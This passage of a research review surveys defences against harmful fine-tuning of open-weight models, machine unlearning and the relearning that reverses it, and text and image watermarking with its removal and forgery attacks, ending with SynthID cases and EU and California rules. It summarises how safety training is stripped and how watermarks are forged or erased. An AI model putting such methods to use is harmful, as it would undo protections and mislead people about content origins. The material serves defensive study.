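Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current safeguards can delay or disrupt harmful fine-tuning, but in most cases do not prevent it. A method called VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is partly what the designers of self-destructing models intend. A safeguard against fine-tuning may also fail against other kinds of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that such attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests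 to models protected by TAR or SEAM from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### What the designers can still claim

Qi and colleagues accept that later versions of these safeguards may do better, and see value in safeguards whose developers claim only limited protection.

TamperBench offers some support for such limited claims. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted the settings of two safeguards to resist a much weaker attack, which was short and used mostly harmless data, and tested them against it. One safeguard, Booster, then reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. After the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever the settings. Booster could therefore help on some models when a company fine-tunes on customer emails without noticing a few abusive ones, but it would not stop someone who wants a harmful model.

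Any increase in an attacker's computing costs is probably small, because even thousands of fine-tuning steps cost little. Casper and colleagues found that developers seldom measure a model's resistance to tampering before releasing it. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

A newer design, PATCHER, addresses one of TAR's practical limits. TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update to the model, so long simulations quickly become too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, describes how PATCHER simulates an attack of several hundred steps and records the total change it makes to the weights, δ. It then trains the model to minimise

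α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ)

where L is large if the model answers harmful requests unsafely and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term covers the model after the simulated attack, and the second covers it as released. PATCHER reuses the same δ for up to 1,000 updates before simulating another attack. Longer simulations improved protection up to about 300 steps, after which the gains levelled off.

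PATCHER's developers compared it with earlier safeguards on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version of the model answered after an attack. In the first column, the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection that PATCHER used in its simulations. In the other two columns, they came from different collections.

| Safeguard | Same collection | Second collection | Third collection |
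|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56% | 70% | 76% |
| Vaccine | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| Booster | 57% | 68% | 78% |
| TAR | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| PATCHER | 18% | 37% | 71% |

PATCHER is far ahead in the first column, but in the third it is only five points better than ordinary safety training. It also became less effective as the attacker used more data. A real attacker chooses the source and amount of the data, so the less favourable results better indicate how PATCHER would perform after release.

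The older safeguards did no better than ordinary training in most of these tests, and TAR did much worse. These results broadly agree with the outside tests, but developers of a new method have little reason to tune its rivals carefully, and TAR's figures may partly reflect a poor fit with such a small model. PATCHER's own figures also need confirmation from an independent team.

Several other designs appeared in the following months. *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving people who try to strip out a model's safety training. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to stop a released model from learning a chosen capability, even from new data, without reducing its usefulness for other work. If it works, it would supply part of what O'Brien considers missing from data filtering.

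*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) claims protection only against attackers with limited resources who can inspect and edit the weights but do not train the model further. It argues that automated tools that edit weights in this way now account for most tampering with open-weight models. A safeguard that defeated those tools could stop many casual users, at least until someone shared a fine-tuned copy without the safeguard.

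## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Harmless fine-tuning restored much of the ability that RepNoise and TAR had seemed to remove, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Machine unlearning raises the same doubt, and how much it matters depends on the purpose. A person or publisher may want a company to delete the influence of particular records, for privacy or copyright reasons. A developer may want to remove a dangerous capability, whichever records it came from. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for deleting records, because using it for both purposes leads people to judge methods by the wrong tests.

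### The retraining ideal

For deleting records, the ideal is a model that behaves like one retrained without them. Let D be the training data and F the records to forget. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining on D without F could produce many slightly different models. Exact unlearning would produce each of these with the same probability as retraining. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference τ:

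Dist(unlearned models, models retrained without F) ≤ τ

Dist can compare either the models' weights or their answers.

A model retrained without F can still answer some questions about what F contains. If a newspaper withdraws its report of an election, a model retrained without the report will still be able to name the winner from other sources. Retrained models also still respond to questions about the removed material. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, give examples from TOFU, a test in which models are trained on facts about invented authors and then made to unlearn some of them. Asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, the original model answered "Hina Ameen", and a model retrained without her gave another made-up name, Raza Ali. A model unlearned with an older method answered a similar question with stray Cyrillic characters.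 A test that only counts correct answers would rate that as perfect forgetting, although no retrained model would respond that way.

Retraining a large language model for every deletion request would be far too expensive. Developers can reduce the expense by splitting the training data into parts and saving intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires repeating only some of the training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes even this as too expensive for large language models. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which usually adjust the finished model to make unwanted answers less likely while preserving its other answers.

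Removing a dangerous capability has no such clear ideal, because nobody has a complete list of the records that produced it. The developer has to decide, for example, whether a model that must not help with bombs may still explain general chemistry. WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, measures only whether a model answers fewer questions correctly. The developer of an open-weight model also needs it to resist attempts to restore the capability.

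### Deeb and Roger's test

If a model fails a test after unlearning, its weights may no longer contain the facts, or it may have them and not use them. To tell these cases apart, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer if

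I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, nobody could tell from the weights whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a model with billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment:

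1. They collected facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They unlearned all of them.
3. They trained the model again on four fifths of the facts.
4. They tested it on the remaining fifth.

Learning the year of one event does not tell a model the year of another. If a model is retrained on some of the years it was made to unlearn and then gets the others right, it must still have had them in its weights. Retraining on some facts can bring back the others because unlearning suppressed them all in much the same way, so reversing the suppression for some reverses it for the rest. As a check, the researchers gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. Its best score on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

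The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. One raised the model's error on the unwanted facts, another trained it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupted its internal activity on the unwanted subject. The experiments allowed each method to reduce the model's accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. On knowledge from pre-training, including historical dates and WMDP questions, the retrained unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

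That figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because it counts answers that a model could have guessed. If the original model scored 65%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 57% and would have regained about 80% of the original's lead over guessing. But most of the knowledge was still there. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the dates.

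Unlearning worked better on the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are easier to remove, which fits the wrapper account of fine-tuning. They had only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, whose invented authors the model also learns about through fine-tuning.

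The test can show that knowledge remains but cannot prove that it is gone. Deeb and Roger warn that it might miss facts if the unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the model. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it does not work for a general skill such as programming.

### What came back in later tests

McKinney and colleagues developed a method meant to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible. It changes the weights θ to

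θ + η G<sup>−1</sup>∇L<sub>F</sub>

where ∇L<sub>F</sub> is the direction that most quickly makes the unwanted text less likely, and η sets the size of the step. G describes how strongly each change of the weights would affect the model's output on other text, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would do the most damage. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the method lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, while general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%.

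The researchers then trained the model for another 200 steps, and nearly all of the lost biology performance returned. The same happened with RMU and another older method, ELM. For these two, even training on Wikipedia text restored the original score. As with circuit breaking, this shows that the methods had only hidden the knowledge. The new method held up best against training on Wikipedia text but failed when the text was about biology. McKinney and colleagues say their method is not an effective defence for open weights.

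Researchers can judge how much of such a recovery is new learning by giving the same further training to a model that never had the data. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues did this in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), using TOFU and a one-billion-parameter model. They measured how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce, on a scale where lower is better. "Pruning" in the table is their method, which zeroes the weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the rest.

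| Model | Before further training | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data | Usefulness before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the data | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Pruning, strong | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
| Pruning, gentle | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

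The retrained model hardly changed, even when the further training included forgotten data. Since that training taught so little, most of what returned in the RMU and NPO models must have survived unlearning. NPO teaches a model to disfavor the unwanted answers. Gentle pruning held up better than NPO and left the model about equally useful. Its advantage was smaller on a model with 3 billion parameters, where NPO resisted training on retained data slightly better and did less damage. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities.

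Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tested fourteen published unlearning methods on TOFU and found that a little further training on forgotten examples substantially reversed all of them. They traced the weakness to how far each method suppresses the right answer. For a word in an answer, they calculated

margin = log p(correct word) − log p(likeliest other word)

In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin stayed higher than in a model that had never seen the data. Many methods lower the probability of a correct word only until the word is improbable. After that their effect weakens, while training on the retained data, which has similar wording, keeps raising the probability.

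Yin and colleagues designed an addition to these methods that pushes the model further from the forgotten answers. It reduced the average overlap with those answers after further training from 0.41 to 0.18, but somewhat worsened performance on the data the model was supposed to keep. Its main form needs a retrained model for reference, which unlearning should make unnecessary, though a version without one did about as well. The addition also tends to overshoot, producing unnaturally low scores that can help an observer work out whether a record was in the training data. It reduced that observer's advantage for only 6 of the 14 methods. Overshooting may be acceptable when a developer wants to remove a capability, but it defeats part of the purpose when the goal is privacy.

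### Harmless text can revive it too

Unlearned knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models forget ten invented authors, trained them further without the questions that asked for the authors' full names, and then tested whether the models could answer those questions. The researchers found that the form of the sentences used in the further training mattered more than their topic, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Questions about other authors, worded like the forgotten questions, brought the names back more reliably than further facts about the forgotten authors did. In a test about the Harry Potter books, even meaningless filler text revived about as much forgotten material as text about the books did.

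A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its own customer questions could therefore undo some of the unlearning by accident. Rewording the unwanted examples in many ways before unlearning them reduced this effect, and also made unlearning faster and less damaging to the rest of the model.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared several families of methods and found that further training on the forgotten subject reversed unlearning more than training on unrelated text did. Further training may not be necessary. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that intervening in a model's internal activity, without changing its weights, recovered over half of the lost performance on English questions.

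### Methods that resist better

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearned facts return because unlearning also damages general knowledge. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris because it has lost that fact, or because it has partly lost the idea of a capital. In their example, unlearning France's capital weakened the model's knowledge of Spain's capital 84% as much. Almost any further training will repair an idea as common as "capital", and the specific fact then returns with it.

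The researchers compared 50 unlearning runs and found that whatever a model forgot before its general performance had worsened by 0.1% usually stayed forgotten, while what it forgot later usually came back. Their method, CIR, identifies the patterns of internal activity that many texts share and removes them from the calculation before changing the weights. The changes then mainly affect what is specific to the unwanted facts.

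Sondej and Yang report that the drop in accuracy that remained after further training was over 30 times as large with CIR as with circuit breaking, the best older method they tried. The ratio is so large mainly because circuit breaking achieved almost nothing. Accuracy on a four-option test can fall by perhaps 40 points before it reaches guessing, so a drop 30 times smaller than another can be at most a little over one point.

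Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a related explanation. They broke a model's internal activity down into components, ordered by how much they vary from text to text. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and unlearning changed mainly these. Further training often reversed over 90% of those changes, but much less of the changes to minor components. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that further training reverses is

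1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is how much the component varies, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c σ² T is 3 for a dominant component, training reverses 95% of the change. For a component that varies a hundredth as much, it reverses only 3%.

The new method, MCU, removes the dominant components before calculating what to unlearn. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The table gives accuracy on WMDP questions. "MLP breaking" is an unlearning method by Sondej and Yang that disrupts the parts of the model thought to store facts.

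| Method | Cyber: after unlearning | Cyber: after retraining | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

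The full combination kept the biology score close to guessing even after retraining, and general knowledge fell by less than a point. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR improved the results by a few more points, but MCU did little alone, lowering RMU's cyber score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Xiao and colleagues did not develop CIR, so their results are also an independent test of it. CIR clearly helped, though the cyber score still rose by 17 points after retraining. The evidence for MCU comes only from its developers, who found similar benefits on two other models.

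These results are much better than those of 2024, but they do not establish that the knowledge is gone. CIR and MCU deliberately target what is specific to each fact, and Deeb and Roger's test might miss facts that are hidden one by one. An attacker could also train for longer. By the formula above, 100 times as many steps would reverse the change to the minor component too. Xiao and colleagues argue, however, that in practice the training signal for minor components mostly cancels out, so even unlimited training could not reliably rebuild them.

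The most recent result has a similar limit. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) describes an addition to NPO meant to make a model hard to retrain. After a short round of relearning, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% with the addition. With more examples, though still only a few dozen, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the addition. The protection was weakening at a number of examples that any attacker could exceed.

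### When the developer keeps the weights

A method that fails on released weights may still be useful on a hosted model. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. A customer could undo the unlearning, on purpose or by accident, but the company has a chance to repair the model before anyone uses it. McKinney and colleagues tested a cheap way to do so. The company stores the change that unlearning made to the original weights and adds it to the fine-tuned model:

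θ<sub>repaired</sub> = θ<sub>fine-tuned</sub> + (θ<sub>unlearned</sub> − θ<sub>original</sub>)

This takes one addition per weight and no new training. It lowered the biology score again even when the fine-tuning had used some of the unwanted text. It worked better with their method than with RMU or ELM. The repair was only partial, so a company would still need to test each customer's model.

The developer of a released model cannot make this repair, because it never sees the copies that other people fine-tune.

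### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

A model may keep knowledge even when it gives the same answers as a model retrained without it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the same result with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

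This exposes a weakness in the retraining ideal when Dist compares only answers. After McKinney and colleagues used their method to remove a tenth of the authors in TOFU, a statistical test found no significant difference between the model's answers and those of a retrained model. Such a result may be enough for a company that has to stop its model from repeating someone's records, but it gives little assurance to a developer who is about to publish the weights.

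Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. It had picked up the English model's behaviour from its outputs, but not knowledge that the English model did not use. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and this result suggests that developers could apply unlearning to a model, distil it into a fresh one and publish only the fresh one. With three different unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned ones, in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

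Distilling into a completely fresh model means training from scratch. To save computing, the researchers damaged the unlearned model's weights instead and used distillation to repair it. The damaged weights were

(1 − α)θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model is lost. A larger α made the result more durable but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. The saving in labelling was much larger, because the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires a decision on all of it.

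Those figures come from small models (100 million parameters in the language experiment) and from skills that are easy to separate. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the procedure again slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by almost five points, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pre-training did. Nobody has yet shown that full-scale distillation would do better on a large model.

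For a large developer, 60% of the cost of retraining is still a lot of money. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the large model first would add little to their costs. At best, the smaller model would resist relearning about as well as one trained on filtered data, which an attacker with the right text can still teach the missing knowledge.

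## Watermarks after the content has left its maker

A company can keep improving its watermark detector after the marked content has spread, whereas the makers of image cloaks and open-weight models cannot improve the protections on copies already released. But a new detector helps only if some trace of the watermark survives editing, and it must also account for watermarks that attackers have added to other people's pictures.

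### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A text watermark shifts the probabilities slightly, in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can check. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, describe KGW, a design that many later ones follow:

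1. Before each new token, the software combines the previous few tokens with the secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" set, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a "red" set with the rest.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by δ, which multiplies its probability relative to the red ones by e<sup>δ</sup>.
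4. The model picks a token, and the process starts again with a new split.

If the green tokens together had half of the probability at some step, a δ of 0.62 would raise their share to 65%. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but more often changes which word the model chooses. Readers see no pattern, because a word that is green after one phrase may be red after another.

To test a text, the holder of the key works out the green set for each position again and counts the green tokens. Take a text of 200 words, treating each word as one token, with half of the vocabulary green at each step. Without a watermark, about 100 of the words should be green. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 100 by chance, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07. If the detector counts 130 green words, then

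z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.24

Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts of this length would score this high. A university that checked 100,000 honest essays against this threshold would wrongly flag one or two. It would flag about 1,000 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which researchers often use to compare watermarks.

If someone rewords the text so thoroughly that half of its 200 words no longer carry the signal, those 100 words will be green about half the time and the other 100 still 65% of the time, for a total of 115 green words. The z-score drops to 2.12, and about 1 unmarked text in 50 would score at least that high. A new detector can't recover the lost signal, because the replaced words no longer have the bias. More text would help, since z grows with the square root of the length. An 800-word text, reworded to the same degree, gets back to 4.24, while 50 words of unaltered watermarked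 text reach only 2.12.

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for language models, also adjusts the probabilities of tokens. Its detector compares the pattern of scores in a text with the patterns expected for watermarked and unwatermarked text (Google DeepMind, 2024). Omidi, Dong and Wang report completely breaking the system in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*.

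### Two ways to mark a picture

A company can add a watermark to a finished picture or build it in while the model generates the picture. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes marks added afterwards as more fragile. Such a mark is not connected to how the model made the picture or what the picture shows, and geometric changes can disrupt it.

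Tree-Ring is a well-known built-in mark for diffusion models, the kind of generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. It writes a ring-shaped pattern into the starting noise. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, describe how the detector finds it again. The software runs the generator backwards from the picture to estimate the starting noise z, then calculates

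d = (1/|M|) Σ<sub>i∈M</sub> |W<sub>i</sub> − F(z)<sub>i</sub>|

Here F(z) is the noise broken down into frequencies, M is the set of frequencies that carry the pattern, and W is the pattern. A small d means the estimated noise resembles the pattern, so the picture is probably watermarked.

Other generators build a picture out of visual tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, and the green and red sets carry over to them almost unchanged. But the detector has to convert the finished picture back into tokens before it can count the green ones, and compression or noise can turn one token into another. ClusterMark, a scheme from 2026, gives similar tokens the same colour, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the count. Its developers also used damaged pictures to train the software that converts pictures back into tokens. That software is part of the detector, so a company could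 keep improving it for pictures it marked years ago.

### Removal and forgery

A watermark fails when someone removes it from a generated picture or forges it on a picture the model never made. Cao and colleagues call resistance to removal "robustness" and resistance to forgery "security", and argue that a robust mark is unreliable without security.

If someone removes the watermark from a generated picture, a platform that relies on marks to find such pictures will let it through, and viewers may take it for a photograph. Forgery can discredit real images. A politician caught on camera could have a mark forged on the real photo and dismiss it as AI-generated. If the mark also carries a customer's identity, as some designs allow, a forger could pin a fake on someone who had nothing to do with it.

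Forgery probably does more harm to trust in the detector. Most pictures have never had a mark, so a careful user already knows that a negative result proves little. People rely much more on a positive result. The z-score of 4.24 calculated above makes it very unlikely that an unmarked text got 130 green words by luck, but a forger may have put them there.

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues tested four watermarks for token-based image generators. In most cases they could remove the marks with little loss of quality, without the original generator or the secret key. They could also forge marks on unrelated images after seeing just one marked image.

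One of the four, BitMark, had looked hard to remove, because when its developers attacked it with full knowledge of its rules, the attack badly damaged the picture. But Müller and colleagues forged it on an ordinary photograph without changing the photograph much. The forgery lowered the detector's p-value for the photo from 0.02, meaning that about 1 unmarked picture in 50 would score as high by chance, to 10<sup>−19</sup>. Anyone who read that second number as the probability of a mistake would have been certain that the photo was AI-generated.

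BitMark's main purpose is to help developers keep generated pictures out of future training data, since models trained on too much generated material get worse. A photographer could therefore use a forged mark as a kind of cloak, because a company that filters out marked pictures would skip the photo. It would have a cloak's usual weakness, since the company could keep the photo until it had a detector that recognised the forgery. Meanwhile, anyone else who checked the photo would wrongly find that a machine made it.

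Zhu and colleagues report much the same for diffusion models, where existing built-in watermarks failed in both ways and one leaked image was enough to make a convincing forgery. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* goes further and says that an attacker can remove any AI image watermark without knowing its design.

### What a better detector can recover

Zhu and colleagues measured watermark detection by AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a marked picture above an unmarked one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. After a removal attack on four existing watermarks, the AUC was below 0.1. The detector still separated the two groups very well but ranked them in the wrong order, and a better detector can use that pattern.

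This happened because the attack had pushed the hidden pattern towards its opposite. The cleaned pictures were further from the pattern than pictures that had never carried it, and the usual test treats any large distance as a sign of no mark. Zhu and colleagues replaced that test with a two-sided one, which flags a picture whose distance is unusually small or unusually large. They report that this made their watermark more resistant to removal. The new test doesn't require changing the picture, so in principle a company could apply it to pictures already in circulation.

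However, they assumed that attackers did not know how the watermark worked. Someone who knew about the two-sided test could try to alter the picture so that its score was neither high nor low enough to be flagged. Their other improvement, which varies the pattern and its timing between pictures, makes forgery harder but can protect only pictures generated after a company adopts it.

Changing the detection threshold is an easier kind of update, but Müller and colleagues found that it does not stop the attacks by itself. A lower threshold catches more weakened marks but also accepts more forgeries and flags more unwatermarked pictures, while a higher one does the reverse.

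Removing a watermark can also leave detectable traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a detector for each of six removal tools to distinguish the tool's output from ordinary pictures. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of its tool's output. A single detector for all six tools caught 97.6%.

They then checked how often a removal attempt met all three of an attacker's goals, which were to erase the mark, keep the picture close to the original, and escape the detector for removal traces. They ran five of the tools on 150 watermarked pictures each, and only one of the 750 results met all three. One tool removed every mark and kept every picture close to the original, but the detector caught all 150.

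Each detector had been trained on thousands of examples of the tool it was meant to detect, so the experiment does not show how well it would recognise a tool it had never seen. JPEG recompression, which many websites apply to uploads, also weakened the traces, cutting the detection rate to 70% for the one tool that the researchers examined closely. They also proved that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace.

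The traces are also evidence that an image went through a removal tool, not that an AI generated it. Much of the training material was photographs and artworks that had never carried a watermark, which the researchers ran through the tools anyway. A detector trained this way would probably flag a genuine photo that someone has run through a remover, perhaps to discredit it.

False alarms would be a problem on a large platform. Suppose a site checks a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 cleaned fakes. At the rates above, the detector would catch about 990 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary pictures, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right. That may be good enough for choosing which pictures a person should review, but not for labelling them automatically.

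Another test addresses most directly whether updates help. The researchers altered one tool's output specifically to get past their detector, and 99.97% of the altered pictures did. Without changing the watermark, they then trained a new detector on the altered pictures, and it separated them perfectly from ordinary ones.

Someone who posts a fake with its watermark removed must choose a removal method before newer detectors are built, which reverses the order that defeats cloaks. They cannot recall copies that other people have saved, so investigators can test those copies with every later detector, although a late result doesn't help people who have already voted. A theorem about watermark removal, which has its own assumptions, limits how much newer detectors can help.

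A company can also check for forged marks by keeping a log or fingerprint of every picture its model generates. A genuine photo with a forged mark should have no match in these records. The same records could identify a generated picture after someone has stripped its mark. But the company has to record each picture when it is made, and keeping the records costs money and raises privacy questions. The records also don't cover pictures that people generate with an open-weight model on their own computers.

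### SynthID outside the laboratory

Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, is the watermarking system with the most public testing. In July 2026 it exposed a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell, whose hospital stay had set off rumours about his health. The mark was still there after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This is good evidence that the mark survives ordinary handling, but it doesn't show whether the mark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

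Other users got worse results, apparently because they reached the detector through Google's Gemini chatbot. People can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that the chatbot looks for the watermark and adds its own reasoning. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it three times about a doctored picture of a woman crying, which the White House had posted. The chatbot first answered that the picture carried signs of Google's AI tools, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it.

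Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) gives a possible explanation for such errors. The fact-checkers gave Gemini an unmarked image and then, in the same chat, a video with a SynthID mark, but Gemini reported no mark in the video. They suspected that the chatbot mixes up results between running the detector and writing its answer, and advised people to start a new chat for each item. Google had not replied when they last updated the story on 18 July.

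If they are right, the marks were intact and Google can fix the problem for every picture at once. That is the best argument for a detector the company controls, though a careless change can also spoil the results for every picture. These are single cases, so they give little idea of how often the detector is wrong.

In April 2026, a developer claimed to have found a way to weaken or copy SynthID marks after studying about 200 images from Gemini. AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened* quotes Google's reply to The Verge: "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks." Google called the system robust and effective, but its reply doesn't rule out that the tool sometimes works.

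A forger can also use a generator that adds no watermark. This became a little harder in May 2026, when OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images, but a SynthID detector still finds no mark in images from companies that don't use SynthID.

### What the law asks for

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, but not in text. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The law took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must also offer a tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

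The requirement that a mark be "permanent" is hard to meet because nobody can strengthen the mark later. A disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove in 2026 may be easy to remove in 2028, when the pictures from 2026 will still be online. The clause on technical feasibility weakens the requirement, since a provider can argue that nothing better was possible when it made the picture.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read, and to make it possible to detect that AI produced or altered them. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, as set out in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and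 deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that a robust method must work under "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". Providers do not have to use technology that does not exist yet, but they must keep adapting their marks and detectors as the technology improves. A mark does not satisfy the law if people have no way to detect it.

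The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these duties into steps that a company can follow. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Most pictures, audio and video need both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark, because metadata is easy to lose. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. The code requires a watermark for text of more than 200 tokens, although it states that the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text. The worked example above, at 200 words, is right around that threshold.

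Signatories to the code promise that their systems will be robust to ordinary processing, including screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning. They also promise to assess how well their systems resist removal and forgery, but performance under attack has to hold up only as far as is technically feasible. The code sets no maximum error rate for either case. A stricter promise would have been hard to keep, given how the watermarks in the studies above performed.

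Under the code, a company may retire a detector only if the replacement is at least as good and can still read content marked earlier. If the company closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities. Users can ask for a signed and dated record of a result, which is useful because an update may change the result for the same picture. Forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI generation in pictures that have lost their marks, is optional. The drafters did not consider it mature enough in June 2026, and companies that offer it may limit the results to verified experts.

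The two EU documents do not settle who should hold the detector. The code lets a company run its detector as an online service and encourages limits on how often people can query it, although journalists, researchers and several other groups must get unlimited free access. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company may use its own detector for now, but the industry should move to a shared standard that anyone can implement, ideally on their own device. That would let a newspaper check a confidential picture without sending it to Google, but companies would lose control of their detectors.

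## How quickly each kind was broken

Outside testers have published breaks of safeguards in all four families, some within months of release. Fawkes, an image-cloaking tool, has one of the best-documented histories. In February 2020, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) reported that it gave over 95% protection and succeeded every time against commercial face recognition services, including Microsoft's. They released the tool that July (*Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*, 2020).

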